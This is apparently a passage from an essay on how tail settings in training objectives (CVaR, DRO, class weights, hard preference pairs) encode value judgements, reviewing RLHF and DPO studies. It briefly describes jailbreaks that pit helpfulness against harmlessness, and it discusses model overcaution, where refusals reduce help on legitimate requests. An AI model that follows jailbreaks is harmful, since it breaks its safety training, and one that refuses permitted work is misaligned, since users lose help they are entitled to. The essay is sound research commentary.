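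"Wrongly" here is relative to the starting model. When training begins, the two models are identical, so every score is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5, even if the starting model strongly favours the rejected response.

A different loss would change the emphasis without adding a tail setting. Suppose the developer minimised the average of 1 − p, the probability of the wrong choice. The weight on a pair would then be proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.10 for both pairs above and 0.25 for a pair with equal scores. Training would concentrate on pairs with nearly equal scores instead of badly ranked ones. Both objectives are plain averages, but they emphasise different pairs, so omitting a tail setting is not neutral.

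The setting isn't obviously a moral decision. If 80% of people prefer one response, the logarithmic loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 0.8. Minimising 1 − p would push the probability towards 1, as if everyone agreed. Someone who wants accurate probabilities therefore has a good reason to use the logarithmic loss, whatever they think about the worst cases.

### Inductive risk and the value-free ideal

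Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether researchers can keep moral values out of technical choices like these. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that they cannot. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. A factory should demand stronger evidence that its seat-belt buckles work than that its trouser-belt buckles do. Heather Douglas has developed this argument since 2000 under the name "inductive risk". She adds that people trust scientists as experts, which gives scientists a particular duty to consider the consequences of being wrong.

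Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies the argument to machine learning. A developer can't judge from accuracy alone whether a system is accurate enough. An image recogniser that detects people with 75% accuracy may be good enough to switch on office lights, but not to help a car avoid pedestrians.

She also argues against a common compromise, which allows values that serve knowledge, such as accuracy and simplicity, but excludes social and political ones. Building on Helen Longino's work, she holds that nobody can separate the two kinds cleanly. An engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one has to justify that choice, probably by referring to what the system is for. Preferring simplicity can also introduce social priorities without anyone noticing. For example, American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 at the same dose for men and women, after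 trials that ignored average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research found that women were receiving nearly twice the dose they should have been.

Johnson uses the loss function as her example from training. Ideally it reflects how bad errors really are, but there are many ways to measure that, and choosing one means deciding which harms count. A tail setting is part of the loss function, so her argument applies to it too.

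Sterkenburg replies in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, that some of these arguments are too quick. He agrees that data alone can't determine which model is right, so engineers must add assumptions. But these assumptions can be beliefs about the subject, such as that a handwritten 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. Engineers can also rely on general theorems about when a learning method will work on new data, and those theorems hold in any social context. The lower limit on k has this kind of justification.

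Sterkenburg does not go as far as claiming that algorithms are value-free. He largely sets aside inductive risk, though he notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument against value-freedom. He also thinks that practical design always involves judgments that knowledge alone doesn't settle. When LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they minimised the squared error instead of the number of mistakes, because their training method needed a smooth loss. Accuracy did not require that particular substitute. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such convenience is a value in the same sense as justice.

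For most of his analysis, he treats the choice of loss function as part of defining the problem, before any learning begins, but he later admits that this boundary is hard to keep in practice. Tail settings show why, since the same number α could either help define the problem or be a means of solving it. In Fan and colleagues' work, the problem is to reduce the error rate and k is a means of solving it, so theory and validation can help to choose k. In MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a language model for the group with the lowest reward, the focus on the worst-off group defines the problem, and no theorem about learning can show that this is the right problem to solve.

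### Why someone chose a setting, and whether they should have

Sterkenburg distinguishes a motivating reason, which is why a person actually does something, from a justifying reason, which counts in favour of doing it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ward, a politician votes for better healthcare benefits for elderly people because he owns a nursing-home company. His motive is profit, but the need to reduce inequality may still justify the vote.

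Suppose an engineer tries several tail fractions and keeps α = 0.2 because it gives the highest validation accuracy. Robey and colleagues chose α this way for their image classifiers. A value chosen for accuracy is not evidence of concern for the worst-off, but whether the choice is justified still depends on whether the validation score measures what matters.

In the ten-user example, the best α depends on that score. Suppose training with α = 1 produces model A, which serves nine users well and one very badly, and training with α = 0.2 produces model B, which serves everyone equally. An engineer who compares average losses on validation data will choose α = 1, while one who compares losses among the worst-served fifth will choose α = 0.2. Validation can find the setting that produces the best score, but someone still has to choose the score. A developer who tunes α to improve a plain average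 makes a moral judgment by accepting that average as the goal.

Technical scores involve similar choices. The standard score for object detection gives every type of object equal weight, however rare it is. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised this score from 67.2% to 69.9%, the score for bottles rose by 8.7 points and the score for aeroplanes fell by 3.4. That trade-off probably matters little for bottles and aeroplanes, but if the categories were dialects or medical conditions, calling the overall change an improvement would require a judgment about whose gains outweigh whose losses.

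Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a score that combines precision, the share of reported cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the model reports. Suppose one tumour detector has a precision of 50% and a recall of 90%, and another has the reverse. They tie if precision and recall count equally. The first scores higher if the developer gives recall more weight, and lower if the developer gives precision more weight. Rudner's point applies here too, because the right weighting depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to alarm a healthy patient.

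A defender of the technical view cannot answer these objections just by pointing to the model's good performance. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes the attitude that only performance matters as common among engineers, and rejects it because good performance on a test does not make a model suitable for every use. A medical system may be accurate on many datasets and still do harm in a region where doctors trust it too much. Similarly, a validation score can support a tail setting only for uses that the validation data represent.

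### A class weight for chest X-rays

In pneumonia detection, one number can be both a technical correction and a judgment about how serious different errors are. An earlier version of *CheXNeXt*, a 2018 neural network trained to find diseases in chest X-rays, looked only for pneumonia. Pneumonia appears in 1.27% of the images, so a network could be right nearly 99% of the time by never reporting it. To prevent this, researchers gave pneumonia cases a class weight of about 0.99 and all other cases about 0.01.

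Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, infer that the developers had a second reason, since missing a case of pneumonia is far worse than a false alarm. A class weight depends on an image's label, not on how badly the model does on that image, so it isn't a tail setting. But it raises the same question about what a number in the objective represents.

Mathematically, the weight does state a relative cost. If γ is the real probability that a patient has pneumonia (a different γ from the focusing exponent) and w is the class weight, the loss is lowest when the network reports

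score = wγ / [ wγ + (1 − w)(1 − γ) ]

With w = 0.99, a patient whose real probability is 1% gets a score of 50%. A hospital that investigates everyone with a score above 50% therefore investigates everyone whose real probability is above 1%. This is the right policy for someone who thinks a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The weight of 99 follows from how rare pneumonia is in the dataset, so it isn't evidence that the developers compared those harms. If the disease were half as common, the same balancing rule would roughly double the weight on a missed case, although each missed case would do just as much harm as before.

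Caplin and colleagues also tested whether a high weight is a good way to train even for someone who accepts the trade-off it implies. They retrained the network on 112,120 X-rays with several weights. The scores closely matched the formula, so they could convert them back into real probabilities and compare what each version had learned. The table shows the average loss, multiplied by 100. Each row uses a different weight to compare the three versions, and a lower loss is better.

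| Weight used to judge | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The version trained at 0.7 did best in every row, including the last. Someone who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore do better to train with a lower weight and adjust the scores afterwards. The gain is only about 0.4% in the last row, but a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that each version was best by its own standard (p = 0.0014). One possible reason is that training programs often use the loss to decide when to stop or slow down, so changing the weight can also change how much the network learns.

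This supports the technical view, because it separates the best training weight from the developer's opinion about how bad each kind of error is. It also resembles a common reply to Rudner, usually associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Here the engineers would train the network to estimate probabilities as well as possible, and the hospital would decide how high a probability justifies further tests.

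Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting a claim about what it is, and that claim may also be wrong. Johnson adds that people may not treat the number as mere information. Studies of software that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending have found that its scores sway judges' decisions.

The separation also depends on a score that someone can adjust later. The X-ray network produces one probability per image, and a simple formula removes the effect of the weight. No such formula exists for a language model trained with a small tail fraction, because the training changes which responses the model writes. A developer can add a filter and choose its threshold afterwards, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their story classifier, but a filter can only reject responses the model produces. Training therefore settles most of the trade-off between typical and worst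 responses, even if the developer chose the tail setting only for its validation score.

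## Whose losses are in the tail

The four views disagree first about whether the tail contains badly served people, harmful responses, successful attacks, or the examples a model can still learn the most from. The moral meaning of a tail fraction of 0.1 depends on what it is a tenth of.

| Unit | The tail at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Response, all prompts together | The worst tenth of all responses |
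| Response, prompt by prompt | The worst tenth of the responses to each prompt |
| Token | The worst tenth of the possible continuations at each step |
| Person | The worst-served tenth of users |
| Group | The worst-served groups, up to a tenth of the population |
| Preference pair | The tenth of pairs with the highest loss |

### One α, two rules

Two methods for making language models safer use the same measure, CVaR, and the same symbol, but select different responses. In risk-averse RLHF, Chaudhary and colleagues calculate one quantile for the whole batch and train on the responses below it, whichever prompts they came from. In risk-conditioned RLHF, Liu and colleagues give each prompt its own threshold, take the CVaR of the responses to that prompt, and average over prompts.

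Suppose a model gives five answers to each of two prompts, and α is 0.2:

| Prompt | Rewards of the five answers |
|---|---|
| A request for a cake recipe | 9, 8, 8, 7, 4 |
| An insulting message | 3, 2, 2, 1, −6 |

Both rules select two answers out of ten. The batch rule selects the two with the lowest rewards overall, −6 and 1, which are both replies to the insulting message. The prompt rule selects the answer with the lowest reward for each prompt, 4 and −6. The CVaR is −2.5 under the batch rule and −1 under the prompt rule. The batch figure can never be higher, because the batch rule selects the lowest rewards wherever they occur.

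The prompt rule protects users against unlucky answers, but not against a model that always answers their questions badly. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the CVaR for each prompt would be the reward of that answer, and the prompt rule would give the average reward at every α. The batch rule would still concentrate on the prompts with the worst answers. So only the batch rule can give extra weight to people who ask a neglected kind of question, though it also gives extra weight to answers that are bad by chance.

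The batch rule has its own weakness because it compares rewards across prompts. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so its training data doesn't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. If the model happened to score every answer to the insulting message ten points higher, the batch rule would select the same two answers as the prompt rule. Chaudhary and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they score responses with sentiment and toxicity classifiers, which apply one scale to all text.

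The difference between the rules is easy to miss. Liu and colleagues write Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse RLHF objective with a separate CVaR for each prompt, but the original formula uses one quantile for the whole batch. Someone who copied α = 0.2 from one method to the other would change what the objective protects.

### Why a preference pair can be hard

The preference pair is the hardest unit to interpret, because a high loss on a pair means only that the model gave the recorded choice a low probability. The annotator may hold a minority view, or the two responses may be about equally good, so the choice was nearly random. The label may also be a mistake, or it may be right and the model not capable enough to predict it. The fairness view gives a reason to put more weight on pairs that reflect minority views, but not on mislabeled pairs.

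Four recent studies disagree about what to do with hard pairs. All of them train language models with DPO or a variant of it. The win rates below come from different judges and comparisons, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Study | What counts as hard | What happens to hard pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss under models trained on other pairs | Training drops the hardest half | Win rate of 28.9%, against 12.5% for DPO on all pairs |
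| Pang and colleagues | Nearly equal ratings | Training uses only the preferred response | 36.7%, against 16.8% for DPO |
| Zou and colleagues | A rejected response with a high reward | Training gives it more weight | Wins 58.7% of comparisons with DPO, loses 13.6% |
| Qi and colleagues | A small or negative reward gap | Training uses only the hardest tenth | 19.5%, against 16.8% for DPO on all pairs |

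Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split each dataset in half, trained a model on one half and measured its loss on every pair in the other. They did this three times with different splits. Models with two to nine billion parameters learned the pairs in a consistent order. Dropping the hardest 40% or 50% of pairs, meaning those with the highest loss, improved all four language models they tried, on both datasets.

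They argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and are mostly not mislabeled. Their best evidence is that the ideal share of data to keep rose from 64% for a model with three billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. They also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. This shows only that mislabeled pairs were not the large majority, because if 30% of the labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong. In a better test, they reversed only the labels that a separate reward model considered wrong, and the win rate rose by less than one point.

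The paper's examples suggest a mixture of hard tasks and wrong labels. Near the point where performance started to fall, the labels were correct but the tasks were hard, such as adding a 15-digit number to an eight-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the top of the ranking, several labels looked wrong. In one pair, the label favoured a gushing paragraph about World Cup tickets over the correct one-word answer.

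Dropping hard pairs also lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on the easier half of the pairs. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%. Part of the fall came from answers in the wrong format, but Gao and colleagues also attribute it to the missing mathematical pairs. Filipino speakers might object for a similar reason if pairs in their language were dropped.

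Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, think the training step is at fault. When two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one. They therefore use DPO only for pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5. For the other 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset, they use supervised fine-tuning, which makes the preferred response more likely. In a direct comparison that adjusted for response length, this did better than dropping those pairs.

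The method is sensitive to its threshold, however. When about half of the pairs counted as hard, its win rate fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, far below ordinary DPO's. The improvement also did not extend to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where the method won 16.6% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 20.4%.

Pang and colleagues also tested Gao and colleagues' method with a different judge. On Llama-3-8B, the method's raw win rate was nearly double DPO's, but after adjustment for length it scored 8.9%, slightly below DPO's 9.4%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses, but they found a clear gain after the same adjustment.

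The sharpest conflict is with Qi, Xu and Jin's *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which keeps only the hard pairs, meaning those with the smallest gap between the DPO scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Gao and colleagues' loss depends only on this gap and rises as the gap falls. For any given model, the two methods therefore rank pairs identically, but Gao and colleagues discard the hard pairs that Qi, Xu and Jin keep.

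Some of the conflict may come from the choice of ranking model. Gao and colleagues rank pairs with models of the same kind as the one they want to train, whereas Qi and colleagues use a different model that has already had preference training. Qi and colleagues also compared the two methods at a tenth of the data, much less than Gao and colleagues recommend keeping. The advantage in the table disappears after adjustment for length, with the hardest tenth and the full dataset both scoring 18.4% and a random tenth scoring 17.5%.

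Qi and colleagues' procedure also does not match their argument. They justify the method by saying that pairs with a gap near zero are the most informative, and they call negative gaps undesirable. But they rank pairs from the lowest gap upwards, so pairs on which the model prefers the rejected response come first. If more than a tenth of the gaps were negative, the selection would consist entirely of such pairs, which are where both mistakes and minority views would appear.

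Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, look for difficulty instead among the rejected responses to each prompt. They generate 100 responses per prompt and score them with a reward model. For each training step, they draw one rejected response with probability proportional to e^(γ × reward), so a large γ favours rejected responses that are almost good enough to be preferred. This is exponential tilting, with γ as the tail setting. They raise γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the model starts with the easiest comparisons and ends with the hardest.

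Twenty people rated the answers to 30 prompts at 3.93 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.82 for ordinary DPO. Zou and colleagues emphasize the reward margin more. This is the gap in reward between preferred and rejected responses, and it rose from 0.35 to 2.72 on one dataset but barely changed on the second. They treat a larger margin as a sign of less harmful output, but the margin is calculated from the trained model's own probabilities and doesn't measure harm.

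None of this shows whether hard pairs represent minority views. Pang and colleagues say that language models supplied the ratings in both datasets that they and Gao and colleagues used, so no pair in them can be hard because of an unusual human labeller. Qi and colleagues tested one dataset of human preferences. After adjustment for length, the hardest tenth scored 17.9%, the full dataset 17.8% and a random tenth 16.6%. The hard human choices were evidently not worthless, but the scores don't show who made them.

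### Pooling people who disagree

When people disagree, a single reward model has to combine their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It may be who the person is, what instructions they had, or even the day of the week.

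In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students badly. With some invented numbers for how much each kind of answer is worth, the example looks like this:

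| | Answer about the grant | Answer about something else |
|---|---|---|
| High-income students (80%) | 5 | 6 |
| Low-income students (20%) | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2, over students | 5 | 0 |
| Share who prefer it | 20% | 80% |

The grant answer is better on average and much better for the worst-off fifth. But a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not how much it matters to them, so a reward model trained on these choices ranks the other answer higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by the average probability that each one beats an alternative, a voting rule called the Borda count. Like other voting rules, it can give people a reason to misreport what they want, so a surprising label may be a tactical vote.

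*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same rule, and that the winner can depend on which other responses are in the dataset. In one example, two types of user disagree about two responses. Raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% of the alternatives reverses the order of the first two, and collecting more data would not prevent this.

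They also criticise the rule for promoting mediocrity. Suppose a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium ones. A long or short summary is worth 4 to the group that wants it and nothing to the others, while a medium one is worth 1 to everybody. DPO chooses the medium summary, although its average value is 1 and that of the others is 1.33. Someone who accepts maximin would consider this the right choice, since the medium summary is the only one that leaves nobody with nothing.

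Shirali and colleagues reject maximin because preference data don't fix a zero point for each group's rewards, a problem MaxMin-RLHF also faces. They prove that only a weighted average of the groups' rewards ranks responses the same way wherever the zero points lie. Their argument doesn't count against maximin as a moral principle, because a developer could fix the zero points with other evidence, such as whether users got what they needed. Shirali and colleagues also prove that nobody can learn the weighted average from anonymous comparisons, the ordinary form of preference data.

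Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that people disagreed or their instructions conflicted. A cautious developer can then judge a response by the low end of its distribution. This introduces another unit, because the tail now consists of the least favourable judgments of a single response.

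They tested the idea on a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one part of the dataset, raters chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they chose the response that did not help with a harmful request. The researchers combined the two parts without giving the reward model labels to distinguish them. Their method detected the hidden context and assigned high uncertainty where the two aims conflicted.

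Risk-averse scoring also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, so a response that complies scores high on one and low on the other. With risk-averse scoring, the reward model preferred such responses far less often. But the disagreement in this experiment came from two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people. The result is good evidence that a risk-averse choice can make a model safer, but much weaker evidence that it would protect poorer students. Risk-averse scoring would also penalize a response that a minority badly needs if most people dislike it.

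### Outliers and wrong labels

Faulty data create the opposite risk, that training on the tail amplifies errors. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, applied distributionally robust optimisation to large real datasets and found that it performed relatively poorly and gave very unstable results. They traced this partly to outliers. Their remedy, as *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains, is to discard the worst-fitting share ε of examples at each update and apply the tail-focused objective to the rest. The developer sets ε to the share of the data they believe is faulty.

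Zhai and colleagues report that this improved both performance and stability. But ε is a second tail setting that works against the first. In the ten-user example, CVaR at α = 0.2 favours model B, which serves everyone equally, over model A, which serves one user very badly. With ε = 0.1, the method discards that user, and model A's score falls to 1, lower than model B's 3, so the method favours model A. This is the right result only if the tenth user is a corrupted record rather than a real person. The method can discard every member of any group whose share of the data is smaller than ε.

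The filter may also remove the wrong examples. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even to estimate a simple average from contaminated data. One likely difficulty is that the filter relies on the current model's losses, so it can discard good data when the model is poor.

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a gentler correction to individual tokens in preference data. It compares the preferred and rejected responses position by position. If the model gives the rejected token an unusually high probability relative to the preferred one, *PORT* gives that position less weight, on the theory that the label may be wrong. With the paper's settings, no position can count more than about 1.8 times as much as another.

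They tested it by reversing labels at random and measuring the share of the trained model's responses that a separate classifier judged safe:

| Labels reversed | DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 53% |

The gains are substantial, and PORT also did better than DPO when close calls were the most likely to be reversed (49% against 38%). But the researchers introduced these errors themselves, so they knew that the labels were wrong. They describe annotator disagreement, ambiguity and labelling errors all as noise, and a method that reduces the influence of all three will also reduce the influence of a minority.

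They also divided 128 pairs into two equal groups by how clearly the untrained model separated the two responses. A reward model agreed with the human label on 82.8% of the clear pairs and 59.4% of the unclear ones. The second figure is not far above chance. Ambiguous questions, frequent mistakes, or people with different values could each explain it, so we can learn little about the cause from a pair's difficulty alone.

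### How to tell people from errors

Asking the same person twice would help to separate these explanations. Suppose 20% of the labels on a set of similar pairs go against the majority. If everyone slips at random 20% of the time, a person who labels the same pair twice gives the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If 20% of people hold a settled minority view, each person gives the same answer every time. Two different people agree 68% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell carelessness from real disagreement using anonymous labels, however many we collect.

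Different causes of difficulty should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Same person, asked again | Other people | A more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority view | Same answer | Disagree, and the same people side together on related pairs | Pair stays hard |
| Ambiguous question | Often a different answer | Disagree without a pattern | Pair stays hard |
| Labelling mistake | Usually corrects it | Mostly reject the label | Pair stays hard |
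| Limit of the model | Same answer | Mostly accept the label | Pair becomes easy |

A real pair's high loss will often have more than one cause, and a mistake in the instructions could make many people consistently wrong. Still, developers wouldn't need to record much. They could give each annotator a random number and keep it with their labels, without recording income or ethnicity. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each choice to even one other choice by the same person makes it possible to improve on DPO.

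People can hold a stable minority view without being disadvantaged. Those who like long summaries may be a minority, for example, but a medium-length one does them little harm. To show that a tail contains disadvantaged people, a developer would need to follow the same users over many prompts and measure something that means the same for all of them, such as whether they solved the problem they came with. If speakers of one dialect made up 10% of users but 40% of the worst-served tenth, month after month, and checks had ruled out faulty records, that would be strong evidence. The four studies of hard pairs sorted their data by losses, rewards and ratings, none of which identifies a person.

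## How much the setting changes a model, and who bears the cost

How much the choice of tail setting matters morally also depends on how much it changes the model. If training at α = 0.1 and at α = 0.9 produced almost the same answers, it would hardly matter whether the reason for choosing one was fairness, caution or convenience. Some experiments with language models suggest that the difference can be large. But researchers have also found that the effect of giving chosen examples extra weight can nearly disappear if a large network trains for long enough.

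### One model that takes α as an input

Work on risk-conditioned RLHF gives the most direct comparison of tail fractions. Earlier methods train a separate model for each value of α. Liu and colleagues train a single model that receives α along with the prompt, so someone can change α after training.

The method keeps the language model's original parameters fixed. It adds five small sets of adjustments to the attention layers, which combine information from different words, and a small network that converts α into a mixture of the five sets. Each round of training draws eight prompts and gives each a random α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The model writes 32 responses to each prompt, and the update raises the CVaR of those responses at that prompt's α.

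The additions made Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, 1% larger and its training 8% slower. At values of α not used in training, such as 0.2 and 0.4, the model did about as well as separate models trained for those values. Describing the desired α in the prompt of an untrained model worked much less well.

The separate models are more informative about how much α matters. Liu and colleagues used risk-averse RLHF, the earlier method, to train models at five tail fractions. They then sampled 64 responses to each test prompt and averaged the worst 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the scores. On the safety task, which uses prompts from Safe RLHF, the score is the negative of a harm score from a cost model. On film reviews, it is the probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment. Higher is better in both cases:

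| α in training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On the safety task, training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the score on the worst 20% of responses by 2.9 points, about 20 times the standard error. Training at 0.9 gained 8.4 points over the untrained model, so lowering α added about a third as much as that training did.

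The model trained at α = 0.1 also did better on the worst 80% of responses, but only because that group includes the worst 20%. The rest of the group averages 9.36 for the model trained at 0.1 and 9.80 for the one trained at 0.9, so the smaller α lowered scores on the more typical responses by a little under half a point.

On film reviews, the gain was 0.37 on the worst 20% and the loss was 0.10 on the worst 80%, which appears to be a clearer trade-off. But the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.25. With five runs each, the gain is 2.3 times its standard error and the loss is less than one standard error, so the results don't establish that there was any loss.

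The film-review figures also can't all describe the same set of responses. If the worst 20% average 0.29, the worst 80% can average at most 0.82, even if the classifier gives all the other responses a probability of 1. The table has 0.89. Random variation could explain the difference if the researchers drew new responses for each column.

### How far the results can be trusted

Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, so results from larger models would be more useful. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia-2.8B, which is 40 times larger, and describe the results as consistent. The consistency is suspicious, because all 60 scores for the models trained at a single α equal the Pythia-70M scores plus a fixed amount for each task: 0.05 on the safety task, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on a toxicity task.

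Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tested only on safety, and 18 of its 20 scores are 0.11 higher than the corresponding Pythia-70M scores, while the other two are 0.12 higher. Scores on this task typically varied by about 0.2 between runs of the same model, so separate training runs would not normally produce such nearly uniform differences. Until another team reproduces the results, the larger models add little to the evidence.

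The scoring was automatic, and on each task the model that supplied the training signal also graded the results. Liu and colleagues used another language model, Gemma 4, as an independent judge of safety, but they used it to compare methods, not values of α.

They say that too much caution can make a model less helpful in casual conversation or creative writing, but their experiments don't measure helpfulness. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make poison to kill a boss. At α = 0.2, the model refuses and suggests talking to the boss, which scores 4.53. At α = 0.8, it also refuses, but adds that any attempt should be supervised by a licensed professional, which scores −2.29. The smaller α produces a better answer here, and the user loses no legitimate help. Harmless requests that look dangerous would better test whether caution makes the model less helpful.

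Chaudhary and colleagues made a smaller comparison when they developed risk-averse RLHF. They trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews at three tail fractions and kept the rest of the schedule the same:

| α | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.57 | 46.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.76 | 48.6 |

Most of the gain in reward came from lowering the setting from 0.4 to 0.3. Lowering it again to 0.2 added very little reward but raised perplexity, a measure of fluency where lower is better, almost as much as the previous step had.

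The timing mattered too. At α = 0.4, focusing on the tail from the start instead of after 30 rounds raised reward to 1.62 and perplexity to 47.0. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that reward and perplexity trade off when training is too risk-averse. But perplexity rose only about 5% in total, and it varied by almost one point between runs in their main experiments, so the size of this trade-off is uncertain.

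### Why reweighting can fade

Weights affect the final model only if it has to compromise. Suppose one user wants a model to output 3 and another wants 5, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the output and the number they want. If the model must give both users the same number, it outputs 4 when they have equal weight and 4.5 when the second has three times the weight. If it can give each user a different number, it outputs 3 and 5 whatever the weights are.

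Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights and that number no longer had a clear relationship.

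Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The first figure is slightly inflated because it uses majority votes over nine runs, but the comparison suggests that a 256-fold change in weight affected the labels no more than a change in starting point did. The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

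Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain the finding formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In the simplest case, once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident. As it does, its dividing line moves towards the position that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That position depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on how much weight they have.

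Tail-focused objectives differ from fixed weights because their weights change as the losses change. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the theory to changing weights, including those used in CVaR and two kinds of DRO. They prove that, with the squared loss, a very wide network trained this way ends up close to the one that ordinary training on the average loss (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) would produce.

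The proof assumes that the weights converge and that every example keeps some weight. CVaR doesn't guarantee the second condition, because it gives no weight to examples outside the tail. So the result is a good reason to check whether α has any effect in a particular case, but not proof that it never does.

### Stopping early and holding the model back

Developers can restore the effect of the weights by preventing the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters partly restored the effect, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They call the result perplexing because the effect of the weights depends on an apparently unrelated setting. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty must be large enough to make the network noticeably worse on its training data.

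The experiments on group DRO, which trains for the group with the highest loss, show how large the difference can be. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy on the group that each model served worst:

| Training | Average objective | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Until the model fits the data | 41.1% | 41.1% |
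| With a strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Group DRO can still help when a network fits its training data perfectly, even though theory suggests its effect should vanish. On a dataset of birds, it reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group under these conditions, against 60.0% for ordinary training.

Early stopping works because the weights change the order in which a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026), a small network learned to recognise four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only ten. Under ordinary training, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it was making balanced progress on all four by step 70. The two methods would produce very different networks if training stopped at step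 100, but nearly the same network if it continued long enough.

### Language models are usually still compromising

These results may not carry over to language models. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, it never gets every token right. It therefore has to trade off errors on some tokens against errors on others throughout training, so loss weights can continue to matter. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier evidence that larger models respond less to loss weighting than smaller ones, but the amount of data also matters.

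In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on the mathematics loss, with the same data, raised the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Larger weights improved mathematics further but eventually lowered the knowledge score. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small gain in knowledge may be due to chance, but the gain in mathematics is too large to dismiss easily.

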